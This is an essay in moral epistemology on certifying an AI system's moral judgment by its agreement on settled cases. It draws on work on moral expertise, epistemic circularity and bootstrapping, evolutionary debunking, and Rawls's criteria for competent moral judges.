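# Trusting an AI's moral judgment on contested questions because it agrees with us on settled ones

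## What does it mean to certify a moral judge on settled cases?

Certification by agreement is a way of deciding whether to trust the moral judgment of a person or, more recently, an AI system. Evaluators first ask the judge moral questions whose answers they feel sure of. If the judge gives the same answers, they declare it trustworthy and rely on it for questions they disagree about among themselves.

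Suppose a hospital's research board tests a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in writing, on twenty moral questions the board considers settled. The board asks whether a man may set fire to a cat because he enjoys watching it, and whether a woman who promised to drive her neighbour to chemotherapy may stay at home to watch a film. The model answers no to both, and it gives the board's own answer to the other eighteen questions too. The board then asks whether a laboratory may give forty macaques a fatal infection to test a vaccine that will probably save several thousand people, a question its members have argued about for months. The model replies that the experiment would be wrong. Should its record on the settled questions influence a member who thought the experiment permissible?

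The cat and the promise are settled cases, which means the evaluators agree on them and feel confident. The macaques are a contested case because informed and thoughtful people disagree about it. A settled case becomes an anchor when evaluators use it as a known standard in a test. A "moral judge" here is any person or AI system that gives verdicts on moral cases. Most of the philosophy on the subject concerns people.

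### The inference

Written out, the board's reasoning runs like this:

1. The evaluators' verdicts on settled cases are mostly right.
2. The judge's verdicts match the evaluators' on those cases.
3. The match shows that the judge is competent on settled cases.
4. That competence extends to contested cases.

Therefore the judge's verdicts on contested cases deserve trust.

The twenty questions test only the second premise. The board already holds the first as its own moral conviction. It infers that the matching verdicts come from competence, and then that this competence extends to the macaque case.

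### Why anyone would want such a test

Most expertise matters only to people who need it. In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) points out that a person with no interest in Celtic languages loses little by not knowing who the experts on them are. But everyone has to act, and can act wrongly, so everyone has a reason to find out whose moral judgment is better than their own. Lohmar suggests that we might weigh an expert's belief together with our own evidence rather than simply obey the expert, and thinks that an expert's disagreement should at least make us reconsider the question.

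With AI systems there is a further reason, since some people want to give them decisions as well as questions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values through reflection, once those systems are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". The last condition is hard to meet in ethics because contested moral questions seem to lack ground truth, meaning here correct answers that someone can establish without relying on the judge or on the evaluators' opinion.

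The same problem arises with human advisers. Ordinary people already know a good deal about morality. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) remarks that it is rare to meet someone who does not know of the presumptions against deceiving and harming people, or in favour of keeping promises. People look for a moral expert when their intuitions conflict or a situation is new to them, which is when they are least able to check the expert's advice. Cholbi has called this the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need anyone else's expertise, and the non-experts who do need it know too little to tell whether advice about a complex situation is correct, so they cannot tell whether the adviser is an expert.

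Certification by agreement seems to offer a way around this problem. The board cannot grade the judge's verdict on the macaques, but it can grade the verdict on the cat, and it hopes to use that grade as a proxy. However, this tests the judge only on questions for which nobody needs a judge, just as, Cholbi notes, we have little use for experts in adding single-digit numbers. Certification therefore depends entirely on the premise that competence on settled cases extends to contested ones.

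The board might look at qualifications instead, and Lohmar makes a decent case for them. Someone working out how much she ought to give to charity collects facts, looks for bias in her own thinking, tries out analogies and talks to people she respects. This makes her more likely to be right, since otherwise there would be no point in doing it. Moral philosophers do this for a living, with a literature to draw on and colleagues to find their mistakes, so they ought to be more reliable than the average person.

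In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert put a similar list of qualifications, drawn up by the philosopher Peter Singer, to Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton. She was unimpressed, because plenty of philosophy professors meet every item on the list and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. The board therefore cannot use training to decide which of two trained judges to believe when one would permit the experiment and the other would forbid it. Philosophers may still judge better than the average person, since a group can be better than average and divided. The board would have the same problem with two language models that had learned from the same library. This gives evaluators a reason to go back to looking at verdicts.

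### Deferring about geography and deferring about morality

Many people would find it odd if a board member changed her mind about the macaques purely because of the model's judgment, even if the model had been certified. McGrath bases an argument on this oddness in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Moral realists hold that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone believes. If that is true, and some of the answers are hard to find, we would expect some people to be better at finding them, and relying on those people should be no stranger than relying on a geographer.

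Yet deferring to someone on a moral question does seem stranger than deferring on a factual one. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a later reply to McGrath, compares two cases. Luc asks Sarah, whom he regards as an expert in geography, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. John regards Stephanie as a moral expert, and comes to believe that eating meat is permissible solely because Stephanie says so. Nothing about Luc's deference is suspicious, but John seems to have left out something he should have done for himself. The realist needs to explain this difference.

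McGrath confines the puzzle to what she calls pure moral deference, where the person who defers already has the relevant non-moral facts and is in a fit state to judge. Impure deference doesn't seem odd. A student who accepts a history lecturer's word on which Nazi was the worst is really deferring about who did what, and someone who asks a stranger to settle a quarrel is making up for their own stake in it. Much of what a research board could learn from an AI system is also factual, such as how much an infected macaque suffers or how likely the vaccine is to work. Certification matters when the board and the model agree on these facts but still disagree about what is permissible.

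On McGrath's account, the pure case lacks an independent check. She told Pierson and Gibert that anyone can find out which weather forecaster to believe by going outside, and which cobbler is better by looking at the shoes. To choose between a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree, we have to use our own moral judgment, which is not an independent check. McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, concludes that the people we credit with an unusually accurate sense of right and wrong tend to be the ones who agree with us about specific moral issues, and that we generally won't credit someone who often contradicts us. So the research board is using a list of questions and a score to do formally what people do with their friends.

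*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different diagnosis. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. The paper argues that John and Stephanie are peers once McGrath restricts the puzzle to pure cases, and that dropping your own view entirely in favour of a peer's is odd in any subject. If this is right, a good certificate should remove the oddness, because it would be evidence that the judge is better than a peer. McGrath would still see a loss. A person who defers typically does not understand why the verdict is true, so she cannot explain it to anyone else or do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A test score does not remedy this, because it bears at most on whether the verdict is correct.

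McGrath describes one kind of record that goes beyond present agreement. Suppose you and I have often disagreed, and more often than not I have come to accept your view after further reflection or experience. Then I have some reason to think you are probably right about what we disagree on now. The cases in this record were contested when we first argued about them, so they are more like the macaque case than the burning of cats is. But the record takes time to build, and a judge who was merely persuasive would build an equally good one.

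### A proposal in a comment thread

A version of certification by agreement appeared in 2026 as an amendment to another plan. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discusses Carl Shulman's proposal to find out which AI systems reason best about questions with checkable answers and then trust those systems on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that systems that reason well about checkable questions may not reason well about philosophy, but holds that the plan would bring us about as close to the right answers as we can get.

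In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader took up the concession. If the two kinds of question differ in relevant ways, why not try to adjust for the differences by careful reasoning, instead of only extrapolating from the checkable ones? A reply proposed that the AI systems should also have to get the right answers in "cases where we're confident which view is right even in unverifiable domains". (Its writer wanted to "supplant" Shulman's plan with this, and probably meant "supplement".)

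A follow-up comment called the amendment an improvement but objected that epistemology involves more than extrapolating from labelled examples, since we can also ask whether the basic philosophical norms an AI system follows are plausible in their own right. It added that anyone who counted those norms as further "right answers" would seem to be dodging the question of how we should assign the labels.

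An evaluator can accept the first complaint and respond by reading the judge's reasoning as well as scoring its verdicts. The second complaint is more fundamental. The research board marked "no" as the correct answer about the cat by consulting its own convictions, and it had no other way to label the answer.

Bentham's Bulldog would rather have graders look at reasoning. In another plan in the essay, philosophers assess AI systems, which then assess their successors, and the graders at each step are supposed to reward philosophical skill whether or not they share the conclusions. Answers still matter somewhat under this plan, because if a system concludes that the Earth is flat, something has gone badly wrong with its reasoning. On this view, a wrong answer to an easy question is a sign of bad reasoning, but a right answer does little to show that the reasoning is good.

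### What twenty matches are worth

A little probability theory shows why the test is attractive all the same. The tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

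The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis seemed than its rival before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards.

Suppose the model is either a good judge, which gets settled cases right 95% of the time, or a poor one, which gets them right 60% of the time. Assume also that the board's own answers are correct and that, for either kind of judge, success on one case is independent of success on the others. A good judge then matches the board on all twenty cases with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and a poor judge does so with probability 0.60²⁰, or about 0.00004. The likelihood ratio is (0.95 ÷ 0.60)²⁰, or roughly 9,800 to 1 in favour of the good judge.

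Twenty matches are enough to overcome strong scepticism. Each match multiplies the odds by only 1.58, but twenty together multiply them by about 9,800. A board member who began by thinking the poor judge a hundred times more probable should therefore end up at about 98 to 1 the other way.

A miss is much stronger evidence than a match, which bears out the remark about the flat Earth. Each miss divides the odds that the judge is good by eight, because a poor judge errs on 40% of settled cases and a good one on 5%. Nineteen matches out of twenty give a likelihood ratio of about 770 in favour of a good judge, and eighteen give about 60. With sixteen, the evidence favours a poor judge.

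The ratio depends heavily on the cases being independent. If the twenty questions are really four questions, each worded five ways, and the model's answer never changes with the wording, the ratio falls from 9,800 to about 6.

The 9,800 to 1 figure also compares only these two hypotheses, both of which concern accuracy on settled cases and not the macaques. A model that only predicted what the board would say could also match it on all twenty cases, and the figure would then give the board no reason to think it was dealing with anything other than such a model.

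## Is it circular to check a moral judge against our own convictions?

The research board wrote its answer key from its own convictions, then used the key to decide whether to trust the model's moral judgment. A critic could object that this seems circular, because the board is using moral judgment to check moral judgment. Philosophers have examined this kind of circularity mostly through examples involving eyesight and fuel gauges. Their findings apply quite differently depending on whether the model's reliability or the board's own is in question.

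### Alston's track-record argument

The obvious way to show that a source of beliefs is reliable is to point to its record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how this would work for sense perception. You look out of the kitchen window and come to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. I want to know whether you are right, so I take a look myself. After many such checks I can argue like this:

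1. On one occasion someone believed, from sense experience, that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was.
2. On another occasion someone believed, from sense experience, that there was a tree ahead, and there was.
3. The same holds for 97% of a large and careful sample.

Therefore sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

The problem is the words "and there was", because I found out about the goldfinch by looking. A camera would not help, because someone has to look at the photograph. Alston imagines an ecology advanced enough to deduce the goldfinch's presence, as astronomers deduced Neptune's, but people would have built that science from observations too.

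An argument is logically circular when its conclusion appears among its premises. None of the premises here states that perception is reliable, but I have to rely on perception in practice to learn them. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. A creature with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) points out that an argument is therefore circular in this sense only for a particular thinker. Using the board's answer key could likewise be circular in one case and harmless in another.

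Alston thought the goldfinch argument could justify its conclusion, despite being circular, if people are justified in believing what their senses tell them as long as they have no strong reason to doubt it. They would then be justified in believing the argument's premises. If they also had to be justified in thinking their senses reliable, one could ask why meeting both conditions was enough, and so on without end. But he thought the circularity kept the argument from convincing anyone who seriously doubts the senses.

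He was less comfortable later. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he complained that such a result offers "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer can also claim that if her ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. We ask about reliability to separate good sources from bad ones, and an argument available for both doesn't do that.

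The moral version is easy to write, with lines such as "We judged that burning the cat was wrong, and it was wrong." A hundred lines like this would give human moral judgment an excellent record, but humans would have used that same judgment to check each line.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The best-known example of the problem comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works perfectly, but she has no evidence about whether it works. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out a ten-day version of what she does:

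1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. Because it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and infers that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She does the same on each of the next nine days, whatever the reading, and ends up with ten correct readings and no errors.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel was criticising reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and her gauge happens to be reliable too. Her other steps are simple deduction and a generalisation from ten cases. A reliabilist who approves every step seems bound to approve the conclusion, although Roxanne has done nothing that could show whether the gauge works. Vogel called this bootstrapping, which here means using a source's own outputs to check it and so build a record of its success.

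It is hard to grant Roxanne that her gauge has given ten correct readings but deny her the conclusion that it works. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings and that a broken gauge picks among them at random. The chance that a broken gauge gives ten correct readings in a row is then (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If Roxanne were entitled to believe that all ten readings were correct, she would therefore have overwhelming evidence that the gauge works.

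Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, finds the procedure as a whole suspicious because Roxanne knows before she begins that she will record a match whatever the gauge shows. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, and holds that an investigation that could not have undermined a claim cannot support it. We reach the same conclusion by calculating the likelihood ratio. Roxanne records a match with probability 1 whether the gauge is good or broken, so ten matches give a ratio of 1 and leave the odds that the gauge is good unchanged.

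In Titelbaum's other example, a King of England wants to know whether a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to spend the evening describing his conquests. If he has had any, he must tell the truth, and if he hasn't, he must make up convincing ones. Afterwards the King knows no more than before, even if every story was true.

### The problem of easy knowledge

One could require Roxanne to know that the gauge works before she trusts it. In 2002, Stewart Cohen stated the general rule that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Theories without this rule let us gain knowledge from a source first and then use it to learn that the source is reliable. Cohen argued that all such theories, not only reliabilism, make it too easy to know that a source is reliable.

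Keeping the rule creates a different problem, at least if knowledge of reliability has to come first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with the ancient problem of the criterion, which rests on two claims:

1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

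If both claims are right, nobody knows anything. We could check one source against a second, but then we would have to check the second too, and eventually we would run out of sources. Some philosophers answer that we gain knowledge from a source and knowledge that it is reliable at the same time, once our beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve replied that a person could make their beliefs fit this way by following exactly Roxanne's steps, so this knowledge is no harder to get than before.

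The board has the same choice. If its members may trust their verdict on the cat before showing that their moral judgment is reliable, they can go on to compile a record of their own verdicts and score every one as correct. Otherwise, they cannot score even the first. Philosophers have not settled whether a way of forming beliefs can be used to show its own reliability. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) still treats this as a puzzle, and grants that if the method is legitimate, it is hard to see why it could not be used this way.

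### Where the fault lies

Some reliabilists accept such easy knowledge. Van Cleve argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and he prefers bootstrapping. On this view, a board with good moral judgment could learn from its own record that its judgment was good, but a board with terrible moral judgment would reason the same way and feel just as sure. Bondy makes this the main objection in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*. Many unreliable sources, such as tea leaves, can be used to produce the same sort of argument in their own favour, so having such an argument is no reason to trust a source.

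Other philosophers think the problem with a circular argument is that it can't persuade, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the premises. On this view, the argument may still justify the belief of the person who gives it. This reasonably explains why the board could not win over a moral sceptic, but it doesn't explain Roxanne's case. Nobody is arguing with her or doubting the gauge, yet on the tenth day she still doesn't know whether it works.

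Michael Bergmann thinks circular reasoning is malignant when the person doubts the source of her belief, or ought to, but can be benign otherwise. Someone with serious doubts about her colour vision, for example, can't remove them by looking at more colours. By this standard, the board's use of the burning-cat case looks benign. The quarrel over the macaques shows that some members misjudge hard questions, but it gives them little reason to doubt what they think about burning cats.

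It is harder to stay confident in a method that has been checked only by itself after meeting someone who uses a different one. Lynch and Silva imagine Susan, who sees a lake and believes that there is a lake, and Sally, who has the same experience and concludes that she is in a computer simulation with no lake, but otherwise behaves normally. Each can use her own method to compile a perfect record for it. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan if meeting Sally shook her confidence in her method, even if her record did justify that confidence. Two communities with different settled moral cases would be in the same position, since each could certify its own judge and fail the other's.

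Barnett thinks the mistake comes much earlier than the conclusion. Roxanne had no business believing the gauge on the first day, because she had no reason to think it reliable, and there is nothing especially bad about using an untrustworthy gauge to assess itself. It is bad to use it for anything. He replaces plain belief with a degree of confidence, which should match the source's expected reliability:

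expected reliability = the sum, over each level of reliability the source might have, of (probability of that level × that level)

Suppose Roxanne thinks her gauge is equally likely to be right always or half the time. Its expected reliability is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%, or 75%, so without other evidence about the fuel, she should be 75% confident in each reading. After a long run of readings, she should still think it equally likely that all of them were right or that about half were. Her opinion of the gauge improves only if she trusts the readings more than she should.

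Applied to everything, this rule would bring scepticism back, since nobody checked their own eyesight or reasoning before using it. Barnett suggests that the rule may govern only outside sources, such as gauges and other people, and that we may use our own faculties without checking them first. He only sketches the idea, but it would suit the board very well. The model is an outside source and needs evidence in its favour, while the members' moral judgment is a faculty of their own. (A member who copies her answers from a colleague has gone back to using an outside source.)

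### The board's second source

The board members reach their own verdict about the cat before the model answers, as if Roxanne had put a dipstick in the tank. They would be doing what Roxanne did only if they asked the model about the cat, adopted whatever answer it gave, and recorded a match. Bondy notes that a track-record argument is not circular when an independent source has checked its premises, and that most track-record arguments outside philosophy have been checked this way. The model can also fail the board's test, for example by answering that the man may burn the cat if he enjoys it.

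So the simple charge of circularity fails, provided that the dipstick is independent. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers who ask for an independent check say little about what "independent" means. Suppose Roxanne installs a second gauge that reads from the same float in the tank as the first. The gauges will agree whether the float works or sticks, so she can learn from their agreement that the wiring is sound, but nothing about the fuel. A language model that has learned its moral verdicts from human writing is rather like the second gauge, and the board is like the first.

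The test can still show whether the AI has copied the board's verdicts accurately, and if those verdicts are correct, an accurate copy is correct on the cases it covers. But the agreement gives the board no new support for its own convictions. Members who became more confident because the AI also condemned the man with the cat would be repeating Roxanne's mistake less directly.

The board's check can become fully circular, like Roxanne's. If developers train a model on the twenty questions until it gives the approved answers, and the board then tests it on those questions, the board, like the King, has arranged its own evidence. A poor judge is then as certain to match all twenty answers as a good one. The same problem arises if members consult the model while writing the answer key, because some of the "human" answers will then be the model's own. John Rawls guarded against a related circle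 by identifying competent moral judges without looking at their verdicts.

A board with no answer key could ask the model whether its moral judgment was any good. Barnett calculates how strong the evidence from such an answer would be, using an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander, A, who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If A says that another islander is a knight, which Carol had thought 50% likely, she should become 75% confident of it. If A claims to be a knight, she should be only 67% confident, because every knight would say this and so would half the fools. The claim becomes useless if the island also has knaves, who always answer wrongly. If all three types are equally likely at first, the claim raises the chance that A is a knight from a third to 40%, but it raises the chance that A is a knave by the same amount,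 so A's expected reliability stays at 50%.

The board would do better to collect many of the model's answers and read them critically. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends judging a witness by the witness's own testimony when there is plenty of it. If the model forbids the macaque experiment but permits the same experiment when it is described differently, the board has found a fault without needing to know the right answer, though a model with consistent but appalling values would pass this test.

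### When our own moral judgment is in doubt

None of this helps if the dipstick is bad. The board needs its own verdicts on settled cases to be mostly right, and Sharon Street has given a well-known reason to wonder whether they are. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, rebuilds her argument, and a similar one by Richard Joyce, in roughly these steps:

1. We have good reason to think that natural selection shaped our moral sense mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs, probably for cooperation in small groups of hunter-gatherers.
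2. If moral realism is true, this history suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, unless some other source with a better history can confirm what it tells us.
3. No other source can.
4. If the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.

Therefore, if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Koon offers this as a reason to give up realism, not as a reason to stop believing that cruelty is wrong. Street's own view is that moral truths depend on our values. On that view, a judge who knew exactly what followed from the board's values would know what was right for the board, but a realist board can't give this answer because it rejects the view.

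Koon illustrates the argument with a planet whose inhabitants, the Transarcturians, are very like us except that they feel a solemn duty to keep out of certain forests. Visiting scientists discover that the forests once stood on radioactive thorium, which damaged reproductive cells and has since decayed to lead. Selection favoured those who stayed away. Koon thinks that once the inhabitants learn this, they can no longer rely on their sense of what is forbidden. If they had trained an AI system on their own philosophy and then tested it on twenty settled cases about the forests, it would match their answers on all twenty, and their likelihood ratio would look as impressive as the research board's.

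A well-tested AI can't be the missing source in the third step if the board certified it for agreeing with the board. Its endorsement would then depend on the convictions that are in doubt.

Katia Vavova replied in 2014 that Street's challenge asks for too much. To show that evolution has probably led us astray, Street must show that the beliefs it favoured differ from the true ones, which requires some idea of what the true ones are. If we set aside every moral belief, we have no way to check our moral sense, so we can't find it wrong either. If we keep a few, we can check it, and it will do fairly well, since evolution seems to have left us believing that we should look after our children.

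In Koon's answer, a physicist gives a man named Pete a clicking box that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete later learns from the manufacturer that the box was built as a metronome and thrown out because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting it, and he can see this without knowing anything about morphic resonance. Things made for one purpose are usually no good for another purpose picked at random, and Koon thinks the same is true of a moral sense made for cooperation.

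Koon rejects the natural reply that morality and cooperation are closely related, because we know this only through our moral sense, which is the thing in question. He compares the reply to the reasoning of a man who has taken a drug that makes half its users see geese, and who concludes that he can't be hallucinating because there are three geese in front of him. Koon's argument depends on the claim that we must set our moral convictions aside once their history gives us cause for suspicion. He admits that this requirement is the least secure part of his argument, and that a rival view, on which we weigh all our evidence together, does without it. Pete's case also differs from ours because he had only the physicist's word to go on. Vavova's reply therefore shows that no one can show that our moral sense is unreliable by comparing its judgments with the truth from a neutral position, but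 it does not establish that those judgments are sound or remove Koon's suspicion about their origin.

The realist philosopher Richard Chappell proposed in 2011 that we think about someone else's reliability first. Suppose we discover an alien species and know little about how its moral views arose. We would judge the aliens' reliability by looking at what they approve of, rather than trying to work out from first principles whether they were likely to be good judges. Whatever had caused their attitudes, we could be fairly confident that they were on the right track if they cared about the welfare of other creatures, and we would conclude that they weren't if they enjoyed torture for its own sake.

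This is certification by agreement, applied to aliens instead of language models, and it seems a sensible way to treat them. Chappell concedes that it will not persuade anyone who doubts our own moral judgment. He doesn't think this should worry us much, and cites Derek Parfit's comparison with a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the time. Nobody could give that proof, but the clock might still be right. Chappell accepts that realists must consider themselves lucky to have started with roughly the right convictions. He denies that this luck makes them probably wrong, because he sees no reason to consider a morality that favours pain as likely as one that opposes it.

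If Chappell is right, the board may grade the model's answer about the cat without first refuting Street. It must accept that its answer key might be wrong, as it already did when it judged human beings. But language models differ from the aliens, who would have reached their verdicts without reading ours. If the aliens also condemned the man with the cat, we would need to explain the agreement, and possible explanations would include shared moral insight and a shared need to cooperate. When a model trained on the writings of people who condemn cruelty also condemns it, its training is enough to explain the agreement.

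## How did Rawls pick out competent moral judges and usable judgments?

John Rawls, later famous for *A Theory of Justice* (1971), began his career with a problem close to the research board's. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people whose interests conflict. *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* (Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila, 2013) explains that he had developed his method in his doctoral dissertation as an answer to the positivists, who thought that philosophers could analyse moral language but should not argue for moral principles. The method imitated science, using the judgments of reasonable people as data where a scientist would use observations.

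He chooses the judges, selects some of their judgments, looks for principles that would yield those judgments, and then tests the principles.

### The marks of a competent judge

Competent moral judges, according to Rawls, have four characteristics to a sufficient degree:

1. They are at least normally intelligent. Rawls sets the bar low because he thinks that ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant ones.
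2. They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and about the effects of common actions, and they know the particular facts of the case.
3. They are reasonable. They weigh evidence before believing things, look for reasons on both sides of a moral question, reconsider their opinions when they hear new arguments, and try to know their own biases and allow for them.
4. They have sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. They understand what each interest means to the people who have it, through their own experience or through imagination, and weigh it as carefully as if it were their own.

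Rawls admits that these marks are vague, but thinks we already recognise people who have them and want such people to decide when our own interests are at stake. He chose the marks because experience suggests that people need intelligence, knowledge and an open mind to find things out in any field, and sympathy to decide fairly between others. He contrasts this with ideologies, which reserve moral insight for members of some race, class or institution, although membership has no known connection with gaining knowledge.

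### Why verdicts may not define the judge

Rawls insists on defining competence without reference to a judge's verdicts on particular cases or the principles the judge accepts. He wants to argue later that one reason to accept a principle is that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If he had chosen the judges because they applied the principle, their agreement would result from his selection and would be no reason to accept it.

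Certification by agreement does what Rawls forbids, and this could distort what the board learns about the macaques. Suppose several of the twenty questions are about whether it is permissible to sacrifice one victim to save several others, and the board's answer is always no. Only models that also answer no will pass, so every certified model may well reject the vaccine experiment too. Their unanimity would not be independent evidence against the experiment, because it would result from the board's choice of questions.

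The ban has limits. Rawls applies it "at least at the beginning of our inquiry", and he wants to justify principles, whereas the board only wants help with a case. The board can therefore test the AI by its verdicts without arguing in a circle, as long as the settled cases it uses as anchors don't already decide the question it wants answered.

Keeping our own verdicts out of the choice of competent judges is also harder than Rawls suggests. If McGrath is right that we tend to credit moral insight to people who agree with us, our verdicts will influence whom we call reasonable. Someone who finds the macaque experiment monstrous may struggle to see its defenders as open-minded.

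### Which judgments count

Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened, bribed or badly informed. Rawls therefore uses only their considered judgments, meaning moral judgments made with confidence under conditions that favour getting them right. He sets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
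3. The case is a real conflict of interests and not a hypothetical one. Preferably it is also of a kind that comes up in ordinary life, and not especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain. Rawls calls this feeling certitude, to distinguish it from certainty, which is a logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it.
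6. The judgment is stable, which means that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by deliberately applying ethical principles. Long reflection is fine, and so is a common-sense rule such as keeping promises.

The ban on applying principles guards against another circle, because nobody can honestly test a principle against verdicts that people reached by using it.

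The board's definition of a settled case requires only certitude and stability, and the board checks stability only among its own members. Rawls would reject both of its examples because they are invented, although the broken promise is at least the ordinary kind of case he had in mind. He would have preferred twenty real disputes from the hospital's files, with statements from both sides.

The macaque case could not produce a considered judgment. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way, and the rest don't know, Rawls counts none of their verdicts, because he thinks it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment on which competent people disagree. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, points out that competent judges therefore agree on considered judgments by definition. McGrath complained that well-qualified philosophers still contradict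 each other. They may all be competent, but Rawls does not use their judgments on the questions that divide them. He also would not let a competent judge settle the macaque question on its own authority, however good its record.

### From ordinary cases to hard ones

Rawls instead uses principles, which anyone can read and apply, to get from ordinary cases to hard ones. Suppose a group of competent judges has decided a set of ordinary cases intuitively. Rawls defines an explication of their judgments as a set of principles that would lead any competent person, applying them intelligently and consistently to the same cases, to the same verdicts as the judges. It does not have to describe what went on in the judges' minds or what moral words mean. It should be in ordinary language and use few principles, since a separate principle for every case would achieve nothing.

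Rawls offers seven principles of justice and applies two of them to freedom of thought. Under the first, we presume in favour of every claim and may deny one only if satisfying it would interfere with someone else's. The second requires evidence that the interference will happen. The Inquisition defended its persecution of heretics by claiming that their teaching increased the number of the damned. It lacked the kind of evidence the second principle requires, so its proceedings were unjust. Under the same principles, it would also be unjust to punish people for holding beliefs without evidence, because merely holding a belief need not affect anyone else.

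Rawls uses four tests to show that a principle is reasonable. First, it should explicate the considered judgments of competent judges. Including many judges and many cases helps, because personal quirks then tend to cancel out. Second, competent judges should come to accept the principle after criticising it freely and comparing it with their own judgments. Third, it should settle existing disagreements, and new hard cases as they arise, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable after discussion. Rawls compares settling disagreements to a scientific theory's ability to predict previously unknown facts. Under the fourth test, a principle may overrule some considered judgments.

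This test uses contested cases, and certification by agreement has nothing like it. Suppose the model calls the macaque experiment wrong and also proposes a principle about harming those who cannot consent. Members on both sides can accept the decision the principle gives, and the same happens in the board's next three disputes. The board would have learned something about how the model handles contested questions, which it could not have learned from any number of settled cases like burning cats. Rawls's only protection against a model that is merely persuasive is the requirement that agreement be free and come after criticism.

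The test is also hard to pass. Rawls gave punishment as an example of a dispute that a good principle might settle. Four years later he tried to settle it himself by revising and combining the two main rival views, but philosophers still argue about it. Alican suspects that any procedure requiring near-unanimity will mostly justify what people already widely accept. Rawls did not expect complete success, and thought ethics would have to proceed piece by piece.

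### Could a board find these marks in an AI system?

A board that followed Rawls would set aside its twenty questions and check the model for the four marks. Intelligence and knowledge are the easy ones. Examiners can test both without mentioning ethics, and today's leading language models would easily meet a standard set for the average person. The board can also ask the model factual questions about the case, such as how the infection progresses in a macaque.

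Reasonableness is harder to check, but the board can test much of it outside ethics. It can see whether the model changes its answer to a medical question when given good new evidence, and keeps it when someone merely insists. It can ask the model for the best case on each side of a dispute. To test whether the model can identify its own biases, the board could ask it whether the order of questions affects its moral answers, and then reorder them. This test uses the model's moral verdicts, but only to see whether they change. Human judges don't set a high standard for resisting such effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and wording swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

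Sympathetic knowledge is the first of Rawls's requirements that a language model has trouble meeting. Rawls's first sign of it is that the judge has experienced, in their own life, the goods that people are competing for, and the more of them the better. A language model has never needed a lift to chemotherapy, for example. But Rawls concedes that nobody can know every interest directly, and he accepts imagination as a substitute. The board members, for example, can only imagine what it is like to be a laboratory macaque.

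The board could test part of this substitute by having the model describe what it is like to be left without a lift on the morning of a treatment, and asking patients whether the description is right. But a model that has read thousands of patients' accounts could describe this well without imagining anything, whereas a healthy person who imagines being ill can draw on some pain and fear of their own. The board also couldn't check a description of the macaques' experience this way, because macaques can't say whether it is right.

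Rawls also requires judges to give each interest as much care as if it were their own. It is unclear what this would mean for a system that may have no interests. Having none would help it meet his conditions against fear and personal gain, but the board also needs to know that the model gives other people's interests their proper weight. The obvious way to find out is to see how it decides between those interests, so the board would again be relying on the model's verdicts.

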